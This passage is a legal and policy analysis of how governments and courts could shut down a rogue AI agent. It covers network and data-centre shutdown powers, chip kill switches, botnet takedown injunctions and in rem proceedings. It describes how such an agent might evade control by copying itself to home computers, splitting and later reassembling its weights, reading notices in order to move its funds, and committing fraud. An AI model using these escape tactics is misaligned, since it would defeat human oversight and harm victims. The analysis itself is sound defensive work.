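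The contrary argument is that Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind when it added the wire power in January 1942. Judges who wanted clear statutory language before letting a President impose tariffs might want it here too. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, suggested that the FCC's claim of authority to regulate internet providers might also extend the President's emergency powers to them. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's claim in January 2025. The ruling probably weakens section 706's separate power to give some messages priority, which applies to "carriers", more than it weakens the power over wire facilities, which does not depend on how the FCC classifies their owners. The section probably covers internet cables but is much less likely to cover the computers they connect.

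A 2010 Senate report, quoted by Opderbeck, concluded that section 706 lets the President shut down a network but might not authorize a milder order, such as blocking one malicious signature. Senator Joe Lieberman, then chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, promoted a bill that would have given the President "a scalpel" in place of "the sledgehammer", but Congress never passed it. But section 706 also lets a federal department take over the "use or control" of a wire facility, so the department might be able to filter out the agent's traffic itself without shutting the network down.

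The government must pay owners for that use or control, but the section does not require it to pay owners whose facilities it closes. The *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a bill from Rep. Eshoo's office, would have compensated providers and their customers and required Congress to approve longer shutdowns. It did not become law either.

A President has used section 706 powers at least once. The notes in the U.S. Code list an order of 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, on the control of radio stations and priority for communications. Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, was therefore wrong to write in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) that no President had ever used them. A future President might already have a prepared document to work from. The Independent reported that the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found that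 staff under President George W. Bush had reviewed a standby emergency document designed to implement section 706.

### The United Kingdom's powers

Even in peacetime, section 132 of the UK's Communications Act 2003 lets the Secretary of State direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a provider's right to run a network or service. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. The provider can object only afterwards. The power is more precise than section 706 because it works on one provider at a time and allows restrictions as well as closure. It does not clearly cover a company that only rents out computers, a gap that the data-centre amendment rejected in September would have narrowed.

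For anything broader, ministers would turn to Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the King, on ministers' advice, make emergency regulations, and a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. An event must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do, including confiscating or destroying property, so they could close a data centre. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

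The regulations must also be proportionate. The act counts disruption of communications, money supplies and health services as damage to human welfare, and a network shutdown would disrupt all three, so ministers would have to show that the agent threatened something worse. The government did not use Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What a national shutdown costs, and what gets through

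Late on 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's authorities told internet providers to disconnect the country. Within about half an hour the main providers had withdrawn some 3,500 routes, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach an address. Service returned on 2 February. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost at $90 million or more, about $18 million a day, which is about 47,000 times the example agent's daily rent. The estimate counted only lost telecommunications revenue and left out tourism, call centres and online trade.

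The shutdown was also incomplete. One provider, Noor Group, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. International phone lines still worked, so people used old modems to dial providers abroad. Google and Twitter set up numbers where callers could leave voice messages that went out as tweets. The United States has far more large providers to instruct than Egypt, which had only a handful.

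Longer shutdowns threaten access to cash, medicine and food as well as revenue. After India cut off Kashmir's internet in 2019, banks and cash machines closed and insulin and baby food were at risk of running out, according to Rosenworcel's account in Law Street Media's *FCC Commissioner Warns of Internet Shutdown Risk*.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered three methods to assess whether the United States could shut down the global internet by itself. The paper's scenario was an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe.

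Repeating Egypt's method worldwide would mean controlling nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. The domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, looks easier to attack because American organizations run nine of its twelve groups of root servers. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses without any lookup. The last method is to disconnect equipment physically. Vermeer counts more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned. Hitting the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work.

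Vermeer concludes that a shutdown might slow the AI's spread but would not remove it, and that people would then have to organize the clean-up without the internet. The conclusion comes from a desk study of an event that has never happened, but the leaks in Egypt's internet shutdown are consistent with it.

### Disconnecting a data centre

Cutting the power to a building is much simpler than cutting off a country. A utility can already disconnect a customer that does not pay or has dangerous equipment, and a grid operator can tell utilities to drop customers to prevent a wider blackout. Neither power depends on what the customer's computers are doing. A utility that cut off a paying data centre because of a program running inside it would probably be breaking its duty to serve.

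Texas has the clearest rules on cutting off data centres. Its Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders cuts. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can also have such customers told to reduce their use or switch to their own generators.

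The law shows that engineers can build a remote disconnection switch into a very large site, and that a legislature can require one. But it is poorly suited to stopping an agent, because it applies to electricity shortages rather than dangerous computing, and an operator can comply by switching to on-site generators, which keep every program running. It also covers only sites far larger than the example agent needs. Eight GPUs draw roughly 10 kilowatts, so the agent would use about one part in 7,500 of the power of the smallest site the law covers.

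Section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the President declare a grid security emergency if a malicious electronic attack on the grid is happening or imminent. The Energy Secretary can then order whatever is necessary to protect the grid, and can direct the order at "users" of critical electric infrastructure as well as its owners. Each order lasts up to 15 days and is renewable. The Secretary could plausibly have a data centre disconnected if an AI agent running there were attacking power stations, but not if the agent were stealing pensions.

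An order to the utility to cut a data centre's power must come with an order to the site's owner to shut it down. Large data centres have batteries and generators that can run them for many hours, often longer, and some generate their own power all the time. If officials cut only the grid connection, an AI agent that noticed would have time to copy itself elsewhere.

### Chips that need a licence

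Nobody can yet switch off a chip remotely when a regulator withdraws permission to use it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for "secure, governable" chips that would need a valid authorization to work. A protected part of the chip would check a digitally signed licence that covered a set period or amount of computing. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until the owner obtained another.

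Revocation would therefore mean refusing to renew a chip's licence. Officials would not have to find the machine or persuade its host, which would help when the host is hostile or anonymous. But the shutdown could be slow. If licences last 30 days and expire evenly through the month, and the regulator stops renewing all of them, one-thirtieth of the chips would shut off each day and half would still be running after 15 days. Daily licences would cut the wait to a day, but a fault in the licensing system would then shut down every legitimate user just as quickly. Licences that renew online would also expire during a network shutdown, which would reinforce the shutdown if the AI system needed the chips but hinder recovery if responders needed them.

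The regulator must still decide which licences to refuse. Sales records might show who bought a chip, but not which program it is running now. Without that information, the regulator could only refuse licences to whole regions or classes of customer.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of many such measures. It rates data-centre inspections and building-level restrictions on chips, including kill switches, as "high", meaning that no technical hurdles remain. It rates controls inside the chip as "low", meaning that not even working prototypes exist. Axios, however, reports that versions of these controls already exist. Both can be true if those versions only unlock paid features and would not withstand a determined attacker. CNAS wants them hardened, which suggests that they would not.

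Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. Every country with advanced chips would also have to require the switch, and chips sold earlier would lack it. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing power will grow a hundredfold by 2030, which would soon make older chips a small share of the total, but an agent that needs only eight would still find plenty.

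### How drastic a response should be

Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much shared infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 responses stay within a single data centre and include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Class 1 responses shut down clusters or whole cloud regions, break up networks or disable robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of power and production, which would probably harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

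Under the proposed threshold, a response is justified when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would cause. This seems too permissive because it ignores the chance that the response fails. If a network shutdown costs $10 billion and has a one-in-five chance of stopping the agent, it is worth ordering only if the agent would otherwise do more than $50 billion in damage. Gruetzemacher also expects that an AI system will usually be in either one data centre or very many, since one that has spread to three has probably spread much further.

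The right response depends on the kind of incident as well as its size. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like those on stock exchanges. Axios reports that OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the July attack, requiring staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If a system works to avoid shutdown, officials should escalate step by step and keep every measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone, because lifting measures early would put them back where they started.

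Vermeer's other two options are for the most extreme cases. One is to release AI tools against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would find and delete its copies. Both would need to be skilled at hacking, which has become more plausible since the July attack. Vermeer doubts that a hunter could have enough freedom to win and still stay under human control. Its advantage is that it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the alternatives, but highly speculative.

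The remaining option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, from nuclear warheads exploded far above the ground to induce damaging voltages in electronics below. At peak strength, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal siding would cut that to about 50 volts, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers. Other nuclear states could easily mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable.

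Vermeer and Gruetzemacher agree on a great deal, but their opinions are not fully independent because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper. Neither had a real incident of this size to study.

### Why copies on personal machines survive

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that Class 1 responses assume the AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control. A small open-weight model can run on a home gaming computer. Disconnecting data centres does not affect it, and proposals for licensed chips focus on advanced chips. Shutting off the network stops the model from stealing or spreading, but its file stays on the disk and the program can resume when the connection returns.

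Officials would have to clean every machine, because any surviving copy could start the copying again. If an agent had copied itself to 1,000 home computers and investigators had a 99% chance of finding and wiping each copy, they would miss about ten on average. If the chances are independent, the probability that they miss none is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

Gruetzemacher describes a more elaborate version, in which an AI system splits its weights among many people's devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when the emergency seems to be over. Wiping a few devices could leave the model incomplete unless the system had stored spare pieces, so plain copying of a small model is the more likely danger.

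Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of controls on consumer computers as "low", and hope to exempt such machines unless dangerous models have already spread to them. Measures against data centres would still do some good, because the most capable models are too large for ordinary home computers. An agent that lost its rented chips would have to use a weaker model and run more slowly.

### What officials would have to establish

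| Measure | Who orders it | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| Closing US radio networks | The President | A proclaimed war, threat of war or other national emergency, and a need to act for national security or defence |
| Closing US cable networks | The President | A proclaimed state or threat of war, and the same need |
| Suspending a UK network provider | The Secretary of State, through Ofcom | Reasonable grounds to believe it necessary for public safety, public health or national security |
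| UK emergency regulations | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | A serious emergency, an urgent need and inadequate existing law |
| Disconnecting a large new Texas data centre | ERCOT, through the utility | A shortage of electricity |
| Federal grid order | The Energy Secretary, after the President declares an emergency | A threat to the grid, and measures necessary to protect it |
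| Refusing chip licences | Nobody yet | Whatever a future law requires |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The President, as commander in chief | No statute sets a test; other countries would apply international law |

Under international law, a state can plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if the breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and if it does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. Destroying other countries' power grids would fail that test. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also forbids nuclear explosions in space.

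Evidence is the hard part of using the domestic powers. RAND researchers ran four exercises in which participants played the National Security Council's senior members responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution, or working out who was behind the attack, emerged as a key need. That need is especially pressing under Section 706, because it is hard to proclaim a threat of war without a known adversary. The British tests depend on the danger, so ministers could meet them without knowing where the agent came from.

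Timing is the other difficulty. Shutting down data centres might stop an agent that is still confined to a few of them, but the agent may not yet have done enough harm to justify cutting off thousands of other customers. By the time the harm is clear, the agent may have copies on home computers, and a court could reasonably question the need for a shutdown that leaves those copies intact. Allowing orders on the ground of uncontrolled copying alone would help here, as it would with orders to cloud providers.

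## Court orders when the operator is unknown

Courts fairly often stop individual harmful programs, even when nobody knows who runs them, whereas shutting down a national network is close to a wartime measure. In February 2010, Microsoft sued 27 unnamed people over Waledac, a spam-sending botnet (a network of infected computers that obey remote commands). A federal judge in Virginia ordered the company that runs the .com registry to switch off 277 domain names used to control the network. US courts call unidentified defendants "John Does", and an order in such a case is a John Doe order.

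All of these cases rested on the assumption that a human criminal was behind the software. An ownerless agent may have no criminal behind it, so the question is how much of the procedure requires one.

### The Coreflood case

The Coreflood program recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. It had been spreading for nearly a decade and had infected more than two million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. Each infected computer regularly contacted one of the operators' servers for instructions.

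On 11 April 2011 the U.S. Justice Department sued 13 unidentified defendants, named as John Does, in a federal court in Connecticut. It accused them of using a botnet to commit wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. Two statutes, 18 U.S.C. 1345 and 2521, let the Attorney General ask for an injunction against continuing fraud or interception without convicting anyone first. The next day Judge Vanessa Bryant issued a temporary restraining order without notifying the defendants, who could have used a warning to move the botnet to other servers. Federal rules allow such an order when waiting would cause irreparable harm, but it lapses after 14 days unless the court extends it.

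Also on 12 April, the FBI seized 29 domain names and five control servers. Dark Reading's *FBI Busts Coreflood Botnet* lists the servers' locations as Arizona, Georgia, Texas, Ohio and California. Coreflood kept running and collecting passwords when its servers didn't answer, so the order let the government set up substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server, the server sent Coreflood a command to stop running.

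The substitute servers could stop Coreflood because it was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check that commands came from its real operators, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). The stop was temporary. Coreflood tried to start again whenever somebody restarted the computer, so the servers had to keep answering.

In *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), an FBI agent told the court that the bureau had successfully tested a command that went further than the stop command by making Coreflood uninstall itself. The government planned to use it only for victims who gave written consent, and it offered consent forms to about 17 state and local agencies, three airports, five banks, about 20 hospitals and health care companies, and hundreds of businesses. Owners who wanted to keep Coreflood could opt out of the stop command.

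Sending commands to strangers' computers may count as a search or seizure, which normally requires a warrant. In its *Preliminary Injunction* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found that protecting the public was a special need that made a warrant impracticable, and that the measure was "minimally intrusive". Officials could send the command only to computers they reasonably believed to be in the United States. They could record each computer's address and port and the time it made contact, but nothing else it sent.

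### How much the stop command achieved

Between 13 and 22 April, calls from infected computers to the substitute servers fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). These are counts of calls, not computers, and one computer may call several times a day. Also, 22 April was Good Friday, when many office computers were probably off.

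The foreign computers never received the stop command, so most of the botnet's decline abroad must have had other causes. The department suggested that antivirus companies had caught up with Coreflood because it could no longer update itself, and that owners were disconnecting or cleaning their machines after hearing about the infection. Cutting the operators off from the botnet therefore probably did more to shrink it than the stop command did. The command mainly helped by halting the theft during the clean-up. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without rushing to stop further theft.

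The government emailed the court papers to each defendant's last known address the day after the seizures, sent paper copies by courier except to addresses it knew to be false, and posted everything online. No defendant appeared, and on 25 April, 13 days after the emergency order, Judge Bryant issued a preliminary injunction that extended the measures.

### What Gameover Zeus added

The Gameover Zeus botnet, which stole banking passwords and caused more than $100 million in losses, had no central server for the FBI to replace. Infected computers passed commands to one another. If that failed, each could generate a list of domain names and check them for instructions. Researchers estimated that between 500,000 and one million computers were infected, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

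In May 2014 the government sued Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, and four people it knew only by nicknames such as "Ded" and "mr. krykypyky". A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania let it set up servers that took the operators' place in the network. The court's *Second Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2014) required registries to redirect the domain names that the software generated to these substitute servers, including names that nobody had registered yet. This blocked addresses the software might use in future, a step that had not been needed against Coreflood. The original order required internet providers to block names ending in .ru until the body that coordinates the domain name system arranged its own block.

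By July, all or nearly all active infected computers were communicating only with the government's server, and the number of infections had fallen by 31%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The operation isolated the software without switching it off, which was enough because Gameover Zeus needed criminals to direct it and collect what it stole. Isolation would be much less effective against an AI agent that chooses its own next step.

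The relief was also short-lived. Krebs on Security (2014) reported on 10 July that a new variant had appeared without the peer-to-peer code. The court was still issuing versions of its injunction in August 2015.

Naming a defendant by nickname has since become a routine way to start such a case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2016) identified the defendants only by the nicknames "flux" and "flux2" and an alias for each.

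### Warrants to clean computers remotely

A warrant authorizes officers to search a place or seize a thing, so investigators can get one without knowing who committed the crime. But a federal magistrate judge used to be able to authorize searches generally only within their own district, which was an obstacle because a botnet may have victims in all 94.

An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure removed much of that obstacle in December 2016. A single magistrate judge can now authorize remote searches of computers in other districts if someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, or if investigators are looking into damage to computers in five or more districts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant.

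The FBI used the five-district provision against PlugX, spying software that a China-based group had spread partly through USB sticks. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* describes the method:

1. Every infected computer contacted a server at one fixed address, and a French law enforcement agency had gained access to that server.
2. The server asked each computer for its address, so that the FBI could pick out those in the United States.
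3. It then sent those computers PlugX's own "self-delete" command, which stopped the program and removed its files and start-up settings.

The FBI had tested the command to remove PlugX and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. It asked the court to delay notice to owners because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the software. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI needed nine of them between August 2024 and January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the PlugX server since September 2023, but one computer can have many addresses over time.

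On 12 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had removed Gootloader, malware that criminals used to gain access for ransomware attacks, from more than 100 servers and had seized US domain names used to control it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and the attacks it enabled cost at least 44 US victims about $28.8 million, according to the department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Removing malware from the servers that distribute it does not clean every infected computer.

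Some clean-ups change a device's settings without deleting anything. In April 2026 the FBI reset settings on home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had been using to steal passwords. Owners could undo the changes with a factory reset, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. Such fixes last only if they also fix the vulnerability that let the attackers in. After an earlier operation against the KV Botnet, which Chinese hackers had used, the Department of Justice warned that restarting a router without further protective steps left it open to reinfection.

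The government could shut down Coreflood and PlugX by sending a command already built into each. An AI agent that runs on its own copy of the weights may not accept commands from any server. Officials could try sending it a written instruction to shut down, but they could not test that as reliably as the FBI tested PlugX's delete command, since the agent might read the instruction and keep running. Courts will usually have to rely on whoever controls the machine to stop the agent.

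### How an order binds hosts and registries

An injunction normally binds the defendants, their agents and employees, and anyone who acts "in active concert" with them after learning of the order. An unidentified "John Doe" defendant will ignore it, so its practical effect depends on companies that have done nothing wrong. Judges have used several methods to extend orders to them.

The Coreflood injunction listed domain companies among those acting under the defendants' "direction or control". That is an odd description of Verisign, which runs .com for everybody, but the company had no reason to contest it. The order's 15 domains also show why it helps to go to the registry. Registrars in Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore sold eight of the names, but the registries for all 15 were in Virginia.

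A stronger basis is the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold an order requiring an innocent phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The company was closely connected to the matter, the burden was small, the government paid, and the FBI could not have done the job without it. A cloud company that hosts a harmful program fits that reasoning well.

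Courts can use the All Writs Act only to support a case that already exists. In 2016 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn also refused to use it to make Apple bypass an iPhone's passcode, partly because Congress had considered giving courts that power and had not done so. A cloud company ordered to shut down an AI system might make the same argument while shutdown bills are pending in Congress. The argument would be weaker because cloud companies turn off customers' machines every day.

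Google relied on both the injunction rule and the All Writs Act in 2025 when it sued 25 John Does over BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. A federal judge in New York granted an emergency order on 30 May and extended it to 27 June, the longest the rule normally allows. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) let Google serve the order on companies that hosted the botnet's domains, "requesting" that they:

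- block traffic to and from the domains;
- disable the servers and suspend all services to the defendants;
- keep the defendants from renting replacements;
- say nothing to the defendants until they had finished;
- preserve records and give Google any names and contact details.

The order's use of the word "requesting" leaves room for a host to refuse. But a host that keeps serving a botnet after reading a judge's findings risks becoming a knowing participant, and its contract almost certainly lets it cut the customer off. The order also let Google return to court when it found more domains, so it didn't have to start a new case each time the botnet moved.

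### English orders against "persons unknown"

English courts have issued orders against people who had not been identified. In 2003 the publisher of Harry Potter obtained an injunction against unidentified people who were offering newspapers stolen copies of an unreleased book. In 2019 a High Court judge froze bitcoin that an insurer had paid to unidentified ransomware hackers. The defendants included the exchange that held the bitcoin.

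In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), the UK Supreme Court limited when a claimant can sue an unknown person. Claimants may sue people who are anonymous but identifiable, such as squatters in a particular building, because a notice on the door will reach them. They ordinarily may not sue an untraceable hit-and-run driver, because nobody can tell whom the claim concerns or how to notify that person. "The person who controls this cloud account" looks more like the squatters, but if only a program uses the account, an email to it might not reach any human.

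In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled on unauthorized encampments in *Wolverhampton City Council v London Gypsies and Travellers*. It held that judges may issue injunctions against people who have not yet done anything and cannot yet be identified, in effect against everyone. The applicant must show a compelling need, the order must be limited in time and place, and anyone affected must be able to ask the court to change it. Such an order comes close to having no defendant, although the court had future trespassers in mind rather than software.

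English law also readily imposes duties on third parties. Anyone who knowingly helps defeat the purpose of an injunction can be in contempt of court, even if the order does not name them. In 2018 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges can order innocent internet providers to block websites selling counterfeit goods. The trademark owner normally pays the cost of compliance.

### Enjoining a John Doe who does not exist

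The orders to the defendants had little effect in any of the botnet cases, because Bogachev and the Does did not shut anything down. The shutdowns relied entirely on substitute servers, registries and hosts, so having a defendant might look like a formality that a court could skip.

In the United States, federal courts decide disputes between parties, and a plaintiff has to show that the defendant probably broke the law. The BadBox judge found jurisdiction over the unidentified defendants because of what they had done, including sending commands to devices in New York knowing that this would cause harm. If no person had acted, there would be no basis for that finding, and any host could challenge an injunction that relied on it.

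The seriousness of the problem depends on who is missing. If someone launched the agent and vanished, a plaintiff can sue them as a John Doe, and the usual procedure works. If that person has died, courts generally treat a suit filed against them as void, but a plaintiff can sue the estate, and a probate court can appoint someone to represent it. If other agents created the agent, a person or company still started the chain, but they may have broken no law and may have no control over the agent now.

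When there is no operator to sue, the plaintiff could sue the host instead, or the government could ask for a warrant. The government could also bring a case directly against the server or the agent's funds, which would follow different rules.

### Whether somebody must have intended a crime

The civil statute used for the Coreflood order applies when "a person" is committing or about to commit fraud, and wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. The CFAA provision that the FBI relied on against PlugX applies when someone intentionally causes damage, and the less serious versions of that offense still require intentional access to a computer. An AI agent is not a person in law, so its aims cannot meet these intent requirements.

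The July attack on Hugging Face has made lawyers look closely at criminal liability for what AI agents do. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a person who knowingly broke in as the agents did would have committed a crime, but that a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorized. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, raised the same question about Anthropic, whose models had entered the systems of three organizations during security tests. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover people who recklessly or negligently release a system that later causes harm.

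A federal appeals court ruled in August that under the hacking law a person, not the AI tool, does the "accessing" (Masnick 2026, *Ninth Circuit*). The hard part is working out which person. President Trump's June executive order also presupposes a user, since it tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers (Perez).

California has partly closed the gap in civil cases. Since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on that rule when it sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The plaintiff must still prove its case, and the California hacking law that the nonprofit invoked requires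 the defendant to have acted "knowingly", so the complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The rule does not help when nobody can find a defendant.

The gap matters less at the start of an investigation. A judge needs only probable cause to issue a warrant, and can grant an emergency injunction if the government is reasonably likely to prove its case later. On 15 July, when nobody knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, an FBI agent could truthfully have sworn that a human hacker was probably responsible, because most break-ins are carried out by people.

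Officials can get an order more easily before they know whether anyone meant harm. Once they learn that no one did, they have to tell the judge, and the order may lose its legal basis while the agent is still running. This is the strongest reason for a statute that depends on what the software does rather than on anyone's intent. Until there is one, the best substitute is probably public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a state sue over an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. A court can order whoever controls the source of the nuisance to end it, sometimes without proof of bad intent. Courts have not yet decided whether a cloud company's rented machine counts as that source.

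### Who could appear to object

When no defendant appears, the judge hears only one side. That is a modest risk with a password-stealing program. The BadBox judge could say there was no legitimate reason to let the defendants continue, and few people would disagree. The risk is greater with an AI agent, which may defraud some people while doing honest paid work for others who would lose something if it stopped.

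The host is the most likely to object to the order, since it bears the cost and must protect its other customers, but it will rarely pay a lawyer to contest an order over one small account. The agent has no standing to appear for itself. It might hire a lawyer by email under an invented name, so a court that received such a filing would need to confirm that there was a human client. An heir or a returning owner could ask the court to lift the order if they learned of it.

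Judges can partly make up for the operator's absence by appointing an independent lawyer to argue the other side, and by setting a short expiry date so that they review the evidence again before any renewal. The 14-day limit on the PlugX warrants unintentionally led to this kind of repeated review. By the ninth application, the FBI was reporting to the judge how many computers it had reached and that the rate of disinfection was steady.

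### The example agent's US servers

In the example, John Doe is a real but unidentified person who set up the agent and disappeared. Suppose several fraud victims complain, and investigators trace the payments to the agent's wallet and then to an account at the US cloud company. The Justice Department could sue "John Doe, the person who opened this account" and ask for an emergency order under the statute used in Coreflood. Only the cloud company could carry out the order. It would copy the machine's memory and disk for the investigators and then shut the machine down. As in BadBox, the order should also ban renting to the same customer again and allow new accounts to be added as investigators find them.

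The government could not safely copy Coreflood's approach to notice in full. In that case it emailed the defendants after seizing the servers, but here some of the example agent's copies would still be running on private owners' machines. The agent probably reads the inbox that came with the account, so if the complaint were sent there, the agent might move its money or start new copies before anybody could act against the remaining copies. A judge could delay service until investigators have dealt with those machines or given up on them, and order the cloud company to keep quiet in the meantime.

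The government could later have trouble proving intent. The person who launched the agent wanted it to earn money online, and it began committing fraud only afterwards. At first, an anonymous account that pays in cryptocurrency and takes money by deception is good evidence of a human fraudster. But the copied disk may contain the original instructions, and if those show no intent to defraud, the wire fraud case against John Doe could fail. This would matter little for the US machines, because the cloud company could by then have ended the account for breach of contract.

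An ordinary warrant would also work. The five-district provision does not apply, because the agent rents its machines and has not damaged them, and the cloud company knows where they are. The provision would apply to an agent that ran on hacked computers around the country. Barnett and colleagues warn that finding those computers could be very hard, and investigators would also need a way to remove a program that takes no commands from a server.

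Either order would leave the agent running on the private owners' chips.

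## Court proceedings against the software or hardware itself

A John Doe case targets an unidentified person accused of breaking the law. An in rem action does not require such a person, because the defendant is a thing, such as the aircraft in *United States v. One 1962 Aero Twin Commander 500B* (U.S. District Court of the Virgin Islands, 2023). To act against an ownerless agent, a court would still need something to seize and a legal ground for seizing it.

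### Why courts began to hear cases against ships

In the age of sail, a ship could damage a harbour or evade customs duties and leave within days, and its owner might live on another continent. Arresting the ship gave the people it had harmed something of value to hold, and the owner often came forward and posted security to get it back.

Customs officers needed to bring cases against property itself because a smuggler could escape while the cargo stayed on the dock. The first federal forfeiture statute, passed in 1789, covered ships and goods involved in suspected customs violations. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that once a ship had left for a foreign port, American courts often had no power over it, its crew or its owners. He quoted an 1844 ruling that seizure was in many cases "the only adequate means of suppressing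 the offence or wrong".

Arresting a ship put pressure on its absent owner and kept the ship from doing more harm. An AI agent without an owner leaves no one to pressure, so arresting software or hardware is worthwhile only if holding it stops the agent.

The leading American case on whether someone must be convicted before a court can condemn property is the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Palmyra* (1827). In August 1822 a US warship captured the Palmyra, an armed brig sailing as a Spanish privateer, a private ship licensed to attack enemy vessels. The brig was 160 tons, but its licence was for a 93-ton schooner under another captain, and its crew had plundered two other ships. An 1819 statute let courts condemn any vessel that had committed a "piratical aggression". The brig's lawyer argued that the government first had to convict somebody of piracy.

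Justice Joseph Story disagreed. "The thing is here primarily considered as the offender", he wrote, and a case against it did not depend on any criminal case against a person. He added that Congress had provided no punishment for people who committed the acts listed in the 1819 statute, so if a conviction were necessary, no court could ever condemn a ship under it. The government still lost the brig, because the justices split on whether the evidence justified forfeiture, which left the lower court's acquittal in place. They all agreed that the navy had good reason for the capture and owed no damages.

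Story's rule has lasted, and courts have cited the case in 327 later decisions, 55 of them by the Supreme Court. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a yacht because a customer had carried marijuana on it, although the company that owned it did not know. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Court limited the doctrine by holding that civil forfeiture can be a punishment, so the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to it.

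The 1819 statute is as useful for ownerless agents as Story's rule. It defined the wrong by what the ship had done, whereas most modern forfeiture laws depend on a crime committed by a person.

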